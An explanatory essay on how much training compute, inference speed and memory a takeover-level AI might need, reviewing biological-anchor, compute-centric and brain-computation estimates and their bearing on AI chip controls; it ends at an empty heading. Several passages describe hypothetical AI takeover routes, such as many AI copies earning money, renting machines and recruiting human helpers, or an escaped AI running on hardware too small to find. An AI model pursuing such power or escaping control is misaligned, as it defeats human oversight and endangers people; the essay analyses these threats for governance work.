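# How much computation, memory and money a takeover-level AI would need, and what the answer means for rules on AI chips

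## What is being estimated and why regulators care

Compute, short for computing power, is the arithmetic used to build and run an AI system. Governments already restrict exports of AI chips, and several groups have drafted treaties that would limit AI development by limiting compute. Whether such rules can work depends on how much hardware it would take to create and run a takeover-level AI, and nobody knows that amount. A takeover-level AI is a system, or a group of copies of one, that could disempower humanity if it tried.

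Published guesses differ enormously. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects that training human-level AI from scratch will take about one consumer gaming card, once someone discovers the right algorithm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes limits on training that inspectors would verify by tracking chips. It calls this practical because frontier AI development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

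The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Scher and colleagues are describing today's methods. They concede that other kinds of AI would probably need far less compute and could make their agreement ineffective. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which methods will produce a takeover-level AI first.

### Counting operations

A neural network, the technology behind most current AI, is a very long calculation containing up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network text or other data, cut into short pieces called tokens, and adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. Inference means running the trained network to get answers.

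A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. A count of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Confusing the two can make an estimate wrong by many factors of ten. The usual yardstick for hardware is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. The standard version has 80 gigabytes of memory, which has to hold a model's weights while the model runs. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it reads that memory, is a little over 3 terabytes per second.

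Most estimates in this field come down to three formulas:

- total FLOP = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time
- training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves. For large training runs it is often between a third and a half, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The 2 in the inference formula stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight. Training does the same calculation and then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. This takes roughly another 4 operations per weight, which is why the training formula uses 6. Some models send each token through only part of the network. For those models, the training formula, like the inference formula, should count only active parameters,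 which are the weights a token passes through.

The chip-counting formula holds for any program. The 6 and the 2 are rules of thumb for today's language models, and both could be wrong for a different kind of learning algorithm.

By the training formula, a small model with 8 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens needs 6 × 8 billion × 200 billion, or about 10²² FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed deliver 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and would finish the job in just over a week, or in two weeks with 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a modest company could afford this run. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the same sixteen chips for two years, or 1,600 chips for a week. A limit on total FLOP treats those two projects alike,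 although the sixteen-chip project is much easier to hide.

Running the model takes 16 billion operations per token, so one H100 at half its peak speed could produce some 60,000 tokens per second if arithmetic were the only limit. But the chip must also read every weight from memory to write the next token of a single conversation. At one byte per weight, that is 8 gigabytes per token, which caps a single conversation at about 400 tokens per second. The chip can approach 60,000 tokens per second only by serving many conversations each time it reads the weights.

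Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token and inference takes 2, so the compute used to train a model could also run inference on three times as many tokens as the model saw in training. Here that is 600 billion tokens, or about 1,900 years of continuous output at ten tokens per second. Anyone with the machines to train a model can therefore run a great many copies of it, provided that memory is not the limiting factor.

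### What counts as takeover-level

An estimate needs a target, and writers on AI takeover have at least three in mind.

Scher and colleagues worry most about artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A single such system could be enough for a takeover, so the quantities to estimate are the FLOP needed to train it and the speed and memory needed to run one instance. No such system exists to measure, so any figure is an extrapolation. Byrnes's gaming card figure doesn't answer the question because it is for human-level AI, although he sets a high bar for human level. In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he sets it at the mathematician John von Neumann's ability to invent new science and technology.

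Takeover could also come from large numbers of less capable AIs. Millions of them, each only about as capable as a skilled person working remotely, could cooperate to do research, earn money, rent more machines and recruit human helpers. Training to human level should take less compute than training to superintelligence, but the estimator must multiply the resources needed to run one copy by the number of copies.

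Multiplying the chips needed for one copy by the number of copies can greatly overstate the hardware required. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that running one copy of a trained model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. At 24 chips each, a million copies would need 24 million, more than the worldwide total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). But a group of chips that has loaded the model's weights once can serve many conversations at the same time. If each conversation counts as a copy, a million copies could need only a small fraction of the world's AI chips.

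Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, uses a lower threshold than either of these. He calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, if it can substantially help to develop a system that does, or if someone could modify it to do either. The category includes superintelligence and the hostile population, but also weaker models, such as one that is harmless in itself but good at AI research. For such a model, the relevant quantity is the least training compute at which it becomes useful to the people or AIs building the dangerous successor. Modifying the model takes additional compute, which may be small compared with the original training.

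Barnett sets such a broad scope for a practical reason. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics chips (GPUs) to train, he writes, but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once the file exists, no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. A regime that allows the precursor to be built may therefore have lost its chance to stop the systems that come after it.

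These targets can require very different amounts of computation. An amount of training computation far too small for a superintelligence might be enough for a model that automates part of the research leading to one. Someone who asks how many chips an attacker would need on the day of a takeover is asking about inference, while a treaty drafter usually wants to know how much computation it takes to train the weakest model worth forbidding.

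### Why regulators reach for the hardware

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is by far the easiest of these to govern. Data and algorithms are information, and once they are public anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to the people who have it. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make them governable: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain.

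Large clusters are easy to detect. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a 20,000-chip H100 supercomputer that Amazon's cloud business had announced. At 10.2 kilowatts for each box of eight chips, it would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Such sites can cover several football fields, and they need permits and an allocation of power from the grid. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a determined builder might hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, and that an inspector who finds the building still won't know what the chips are computing. Smaller sites are also harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot a site of about 10,000 H100s, whereas 100 fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside.

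Chips are also excludable, unlike published algorithms. Whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. A cloud company can turn a customer away, and a government can block a shipment. Even a hacker who steals time on a cluster loses access when the owner notices.

Compute is quantifiable because every chip has a measurable speed, memory size and bandwidth. Inspectors can therefore use the chip-counting formula to calculate the most FLOP a site could have performed since their last visit. Regulators also use this arithmetic to add up the FLOP behind a particular model and decide whether a rule covers it. Sastry and colleagues note that methods for calculating a model's total were not yet fully standardised when they wrote.

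The supply chain for advanced chips is also concentrated in a few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the supply chain was still this concentrated in 2026. They think this means governments could in principle halt all production of new AI chips if tracking failed.

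A finished model is much harder to govern than the machines that produced it. Sastry and colleagues rate models as hard to detect and quantify. They also doubt that rules on deployment alone could contain the worst risks, since a single copy runs on little hardware and thieves can take the weights. Regulators therefore have reason to focus on the training run, the one stage at which a dangerous AI should still need a lot of equipment in one place, or at least under one owner's control.

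### The assumption underneath

All of this assumes that nobody can create a dangerous system with few enough chips to hide. Barnett splits this assumption into two conditions: training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters, and the models people can train below the legal limit stay harmless.

Clever engineering could remove the need for large clusters without reducing the total FLOP required. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips each might together carry out one large training run. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres.

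Awkward cases already exist below the limit. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point to AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold. It reached superhuman performance using fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of the compute behind models like GPT-4. AlphaFold 2 does not threaten any government, but it shows that a narrow system can outperform humans with an amount of compute that a rule aimed at frontier models would not cover.

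Heim and colleagues also accept that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability. They think the effect on regulation depends on whether danger comes from an AI's capability relative to other AIs or from its absolute capability. If relative capability matters, the biggest clusters will probably keep producing the strongest AI, and regulators can keep watching those clusters. Byrnes disagrees in his 2023 post. He argues that whether an AI can manufacture a pandemic depends mostly on its absolute capability, and that the owners of stronger systems may never use them for defence. Byrnes's argument is stronger, at least for takeover risk. An AI capable of takeover on a small cluster is dangerous even if larger clusters run stronger systems, unless somebody has already put those larger clusters to work on stopping it.

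The proposals also deliberately exclude small machines. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing to protect privacy and ordinary users, and Koopmanschap and Barten confine their analysis to AI accelerators, leaving consumer graphics cards for later research. These choices are sensible if a dangerous AI needs thousands of data-centre chips, but if it needs only one gaming card, the relevant hardware is already in private homes and outside the rules.

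## How much computation training would take

The best-known attempt to extrapolate the training compute for a very powerful AI is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI, or transformative AI, means a trained model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, according to a guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI. Cotra asks how many FLOP it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020.

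### Six anchors from biology

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and some process produced it. Cotra chooses six biological quantities that might resemble a training run. The highest resulting estimate of training computation is 10¹³ times the lowest.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run. Cotra's central estimate of the brain's speed is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and she allows 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach peak productivity:

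10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is small by the standards of the AI industry. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP by the training formula (6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens).

Cotra doesn't think the algorithms of 2020 could learn as efficiently as a child, so she multiplies the estimate by about 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-3 had read as much as a person could in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a feel for faces, language and physics that a network would have to learn. She then raises her median to 10²⁸, because companies could already afford much of the range below that and would have had a strong motive to use that much computation if it were enough.

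The evolution anchor treats the whole history of animal nervous systems as the training run. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Since most animals have tiny nervous systems, Cotra uses a nematode worm as the average ancestor, with 10²¹ of them alive at any moment:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

There are good reasons to think this estimate is too high. Wild populations are far larger than a search for intelligence requires, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than the world's animals perform in one second. If researchers could do no better than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. On the other hand, the estimate counts only nervous systems and leaves out the computation needed to simulate the bodies and surroundings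 in which selection took place. Cotra says she has spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

Three more anchors use only the brain's speed. Cotra assumes that a transformative model would need ten times the brain's FLOP/s, to allow for worse design, and about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the number that a present-day architecture would have at that speed. Her formula is:

- training FLOP = speed × horizon × number of data points
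- number of data points ≈ 1,700 × parameters^0.8

Speed here means FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to handle as much material as a person handles in one second. The second line is extrapolated from the amount of data that earlier models needed. The horizon is how much experience the model needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word, but could be years for some strategic skills.

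Cotra divides the possibilities into a short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes), a medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) and a long horizon (12 days to 32 years). With 32 seconds, the middle of the short range, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Her median is nearer 10³¹ because she uses a probability distribution for each input instead of a single value.

She calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. It could be long, because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as quickly as a person does, and natural selection produced that ability with feedback that took a generation to arrive. But trainers might be able to shorten it by rewarding good short steps, or short skills might carry over to long tasks. In one of her simple models, a fixed fraction of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what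 remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Training FLOP rises in proportion to the horizon, so this difference in the fraction changes the estimate by a factor of about 150,000.

The genome anchor has a long horizon but only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in human DNA. The idea is that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and researchers might do something similar. Nobody knew how to build such a network in 2020. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. Cotra also points out that if this anchor were right, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP should have been enough to train a model that learns a new video game in about an hour, as people do, but no one had managed that despite various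 attempts.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP (2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain speed, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain speed, parameters from DNA | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain speed, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain speed, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
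| Evolution | All nervous systems in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Each median is the middle of a wide distribution. Before combining the distributions, Cotra sets the probability of anything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, to about zero. She also reduces the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions towards the top. Then, for each amount of compute, she takes a weighted average of the chances that it is enough under each anchor. The three anchors with the lowest medians have 35% of the weight and the medium horizon brings the total to 65%, so the median of the combined distribution is probably between 10³⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP.

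If each of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the worldwide total mentioned earlier matched an H100 running at 40% of its peak, together they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. With the algorithms of 2020, even the training computation in the short-horizon anchor would take all of them 40 years.

Cotra makes clear that the weights are her personal judgement. They matter little for predicting a date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that her forecast barely changes if only a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days is kept. The weights matter much more for regulation. Someone setting a legal limit on training needs to know how likely a small amount of compute is to be enough, and that depends almost entirely on the weights of the anchors that require the least compute and the shape of their distributions.

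### Davidson's model and partial automation

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which the foundation Open Philanthropy published in 2023, builds on Cotra's work. Davidson starts from a training requirement and asks what happens when AI that can do some of the work helps produce AI that can do the rest. His best guess is that training AI to perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as human professionals would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He estimates that training AI to perform 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10³² FLOP.

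Nobody would have to carry out 10³⁶ physical operations, because Davidson counts effective compute:

effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If software quality doubles, each physical FLOP counts as two FLOP of effective compute. In the simulation, the effective compute in the largest training run determines what share of tasks AI can do. AI that does those tasks speeds up research on software and chips and makes the economy richer, and these changes increase the effective compute available for the next run.

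Davidson calculates the boost from the share of tasks that AI has taken over. If AI does a fraction x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 1 − x, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). It can rise further because there may be far more AIs than the workers they replaced, although the tasks that still need people eventually limit the gain. His best guess for the maximum is 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply output by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters would multiply it by 4 to 64.

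In his simplest calculation, where only human investment drives progress, going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes about eight years. The full model with his best-guess inputs gives about five years, and the median of his simulations is about three. His median date for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's, even though he uses the same distribution of training requirements.

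The weakest input is the gap between 10³² and 10³⁶. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest about two. He settles on four and considers anything from one to eight plausible. The model leaves out shortages of data and training environments, and the delay between developing an AI and using it. It also assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough in 2020, so the 10³⁶ estimate is meaningless if today's methods can't produce such a system at any scale.

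Davidson's most useful result for hardware rules is that the first dangerous training run may come long before a run that meets the full computation requirement. He assumes AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so by the time AI can do 20% of all economic tasks, it could already be doing, say, 40% of the tasks in software and chip research. That automation would speed up the research and bring the full requirement within reach. A regulator who waits for runs near that requirement would be too late to prevent the speed-up.

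### Prediction error and the direct approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed a method in 2023, the direct approach, that does without biology altogether. It relies on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A scaling law relates the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on to its loss, the average error in its predictions of the next token. The calculation goes as follows:

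1. Split the loss into two parts. Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest is the model's excess loss, which shrinks as compute grows.
2. Treat the excess as evidence. It equals the average amount of information per token that a perfect judge gets about whether a text came from the model or from a person. If the excess is 0.02 nats (a nat is a unit of information), a judge who starts at even odds needs about 230 tokens to become 99% sure, because that takes ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats.
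3. Choose a length of text that would matter, such as a scientific paper, and allow for the fact that human judges need more text than a perfect one.
4. Find the excess loss at which the judge would still be unsure at the end of the text, and use the scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach it.

The answer is an upper bound for work that consists of writing. If nobody can tell a model's papers from a scientist's, the model can presumably do that part of the scientist's job. But a model could be just as useful with an odd style that made its papers easy to recognize, and this would take less compute.

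The bound is very sensitive to the length of text. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the excess loss falls by about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute, so a text ten times as long takes about 3 million times as much compute. The choice between a 1,000-token memo and a 10,000-token paper as the right test is a matter of opinion, and it changes the estimate by that factor.

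More generally, scaling laws predict only loss. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why this falls short of what a treaty needs. Loss is an average over all kinds of text. It falls when a model learns to punctuate and also when it learns to find security holes, and the formula doesn't show which skill the model has learned. Forecasting danger therefore requires connecting loss to what a model can do in the world. Barnett and Besiroglu use indistinguishability to make this connection. Other researchers have shown that compute correlates with benchmark scores, but this approach needs a benchmark that corresponds to the dangerous ability, and such benchmarks are notoriously hard to make.

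MIRI adds that a scaling law holds only for fixed algorithms and data quality, and both are improving quickly. Compute used after the initial training, or while the model is answering a question, also affects performance in ways that researchers understand less well. MIRI concludes that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher.

The direct approach can bound the compute for a population of human-level AIs, but it doesn't apply to a single system that is much smarter than any person. A perfect imitator of human text would be only as capable as the people who wrote it.

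### Whether biology constrains a designed system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks the biological method is fundamentally unsound. In a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing how much one consumes is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but that doesn't mean a human-level AI must do the same, or that it should have arrived once engineers could supply computers with that much power. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared brains with computers in the 1980s and expected machines to match people by about 2010. Human-level AI had not arrived by then, even though the hardware had become available more or less when he expected.

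Yudkowsky also doubts that a smooth rate of improvement can represent progress in algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 account of the dispute, includes his challenge to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, but only the techniques of 2006. If the compute needed for a task halves about every three years, as Cotra roughly assumed, then ten times the hardware should make up for being ten years behind. The extra hardware almost certainly wouldn't have been enough, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to find out how to train deep networks.

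Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the foundation that commissioned Cotra's report, replies to sceptics in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI is likely. The anchors describe a crude way of building AI, by trial and error on an enormous scale. If that would work with some amount of compute, a cleverer method can only lower the requirement. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he therefore calls the evolution anchor very conservative and says it is hard to rule out a far more efficient route.

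Karnofsky's reply works for his purpose, because someone asking whether transformative AI is plausible this century can learn a lot from even a soft upper bound. But it is of very little use to a chip regulator, who needs a lower bound to set a safe limit on training. Karnofsky does not claim that the anchors provide one. Yudkowsky is right that the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime doesn't show that a designed system needs at least 10²⁴, or that 10²⁴ would be enough.

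### The estimates against the models of 2025 and 2026

The largest published estimate of the compute used to train a single model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. About 145,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take 100 days to do that much computation. Epoch AI reports that Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022. MIRI estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, around a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, and places both models near the frontier of their time. There appear to be no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the real maximum may be well above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

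These totals aren't directly comparable with Cotra's anchors, because algorithms have improved since 2020. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on Epoch's data, puts the improvement at a factor of three per year. At that rate, one FLOP in 2025 achieves as much as about 240 did in 2020, so Grok 4's training counts as roughly 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. At the much slower rate Cotra expected, it counts as only about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

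At the faster rate, Grok 4 is well past the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ and isn't a takeover-level AI. The lifetime anchor therefore looks too low as a forecast for current methods. The original 10²⁴ figure is still untested, though, because it applies to an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a child, which nobody has.

The short-horizon anchor is also untested, but will probably be tested soon. Six years of threefold annual improvement would cut its 10³¹ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²⁸, less than 30 times what Grok 4's training used. The medium-horizon anchor is thousands of times higher. The genome anchor is untested too, because it requires an architecture that no one has built.

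The long-horizon and evolution anchors look too high, judging by what current models can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long they would take a human. According to Astral Codex Ten, models have moved from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of several hours and are approaching a full day. Most of their training consisted of predicting one token at a time. This suggests that skills learned with quick feedback carry over to longer work, as Cotra thought they might, and that much of this work doesn't require year-long training episodes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers also train recent models on longer exercises, and a model that can work for a day may still be unable to run a project for a year.

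Astral Codex Ten instead concludes from the same results that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out, since models have passed that stage without becoming AGI, or human-level general AI. This seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's horizon is the delay before feedback during training, while METR's is the length of task the finished model can manage. A model trained only on feedback that arrives within seconds could still end up able to do a month of work.

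The dates forecast from the anchors are weak evidence about the training requirement, because they also depend on the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. The original dates were too late. Few people now expect AGI as late as the 2050s, as Cotra's report did. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 review by John Crox, who reran Davidson's model with measured growth rates, and the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. The main error was in the speed of algorithmic progress. The new date is plausible, but the model's training requirement is still a guess. If that guess were a thousand times too high, somewhat slower progress would give the same date.

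### Task length in place of FLOP

Some forecasters have stopped estimating a FLOP requirement directly. The AI Futures team, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimate the length of task an AI must be able to complete before it can seriously speed up its own development, then extrapolate METR's trend to that length. Astral Codex Ten reports that their guess for the task length is between a few weeks and a few months. They also estimate how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help, which is close to the quantity that drives Davidson's loop.

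Task length has an advantage over FLOP as a basis for forecasts because METR can measure it on each new model, whereas nobody can observe how much compute a transformative model would have needed with 2020 algorithms. Task length also reflects every source of improvement, including the computation models spend thinking before they answer, which training FLOP leaves out. In 2024, developers found that models do much better with more of this computation, and the trend in task length became steeper.

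The method also relies on a judgement about the required task length, and METR's tasks may be tidier than the same work in a company. METR warned in May 2026, in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so a forecast that depends on tasks of several weeks has to extend the trend well past the last reliable measurement.

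Task length is also less useful to someone who regulates chips, because the number of chips in a building doesn't show how long a task the resulting model will be able to complete. Even if task length is the better guide to danger, regulators writing a hardware rule still have to convert it into training compute, and the conversion changes whenever the algorithms improve.

### From an economic target to a takeover

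All of these methods estimate something other than takeover. Cotra has in mind a model that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast. Karnofsky describes the target as AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. The AI Futures team looks for the point at which AI development starts to accelerate itself.

Davidson comes closest. He writes that by the time AI can replace all human cognitive work, there will very likely be AI that could permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to. This is his opinion and doesn't come from the simulation. He says the simulation can't predict when AI will be superhuman at persuasion or deception, or whether an unaligned AI would kill everyone.

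To turn any of these targets into an estimate for takeover, one would have to estimate which abilities an AI needs to win, how many copies it could run, and what opposing humans and AIs could do. The result could be higher than the economic figure, because defenders would have powerful AI too and because doing a job well is different from defeating people who are trying to stop you. It could also be lower, because an AI doesn't need to be good at accounting, nursing or teaching to seize power. A system that excels at hacking, persuasion and AI research might be enough, and Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP for all cognitive tasks is a poor guide to how much training that narrower set of skills would take.

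## Speed and memory needed to run one system

Training happens once, but a takeover-level AI needs hardware for as long as it runs. Governments could hope to find and switch off the chips running an escaped AI if each copy needs thousands of them in a data centre, but would have very little chance if a copy can run on a gaming computer. The hardware requirement also affects whether an AI could manage without people. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes imagines an AI on an otherwise empty Earth that builds robots out of salvaged car parts. He points out that the plan fails if controlling each robot takes 10,000 GPUs.

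The main requirements are arithmetic speed and memory. Nobody can measure either for an AI that doesn't exist, so most estimates start from the human brain.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to do any mental task a brain can do. Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain draws on his work.

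Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation it would take to imitate the brain's cells. The total depends on how much detail the imitation includes. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose earlier study he cites, estimated that simulating the brain's protein complexes would take 10²⁷ FLOP/s and simulating single molecules would take 10⁴³. Carlsmith thinks nearly all of this detail is unnecessary. What happens inside a cell can affect a person's performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest.

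Most of these signals are spikes, electrical pulses that pass from one neuron to others through junctions called synapses. The cost of imitating them is:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike through a synapse

- **Synapses:** 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.
- **Spikes per second:** 0.1 to 1 on average. Many earlier estimates used 100. Carlsmith goes much lower because spikes take energy. According to a 2003 calculation that he cites, an average of 1.8 per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.
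- **FLOP per spike:** 1 to 100. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a single addition can represent that. The higher figure leaves room for complications, such as the way the effect builds up and fades.

The first two inputs give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. Multiplying by the third gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

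Computation is also needed to model when each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, this again comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, but this is more uncertain, and some of his experts were open to much higher numbers. He expects the brain's other signals, such as the larger molecules that neurons release into the space around them, to add little because they are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed.

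The method counts no computation for a synapse while no spike is arriving. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and this number would have to be multiplied by the FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, but it matters on today's chips, which are much better at updating all synapses at once than at skipping idle ones.

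### His other methods and their spread

Carlsmith also considers three other methods. One of them, the functional method, starts with the computation needed to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, when it does more. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as he estimated. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith starts from a program that sorts photographs into categories, then makes what he calls "very made-up" guesses about how much of the cortex does similar work and how much better people are at it.

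The limit method starts from the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information, which limits how many ordinary FLOP/s an ideal computer could perform on the brain's 20 watts. The real requirement could exceed this limit, because the brain might use operations that erase less, but several experts were confident that it is far lower.

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith gives two examples but hasn't checked either. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, thought the brain looked no better than a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. The research group AI Impacts used a different measure of communication and got an answer at least 100 times higher.

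| Method | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, Moravec's retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, neural-network models of the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication, Christiano | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication, AI Impacts | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the task has less than a 10% chance of requiring more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. The first speed is the peak of one H100, and the second is the combined peak of a million. He finds the arguments for numbers below the mechanistic range more convincing than those for numbers above it, but admits that his choice of experts may have favoured low estimates.

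None of these figures is a minimum. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not how few would do. He also assumes that the computer has all the memory it needs and can access it fast enough. That assumption is the weak point when people apply his numbers to real chips.

### Byrnes and the gaming card

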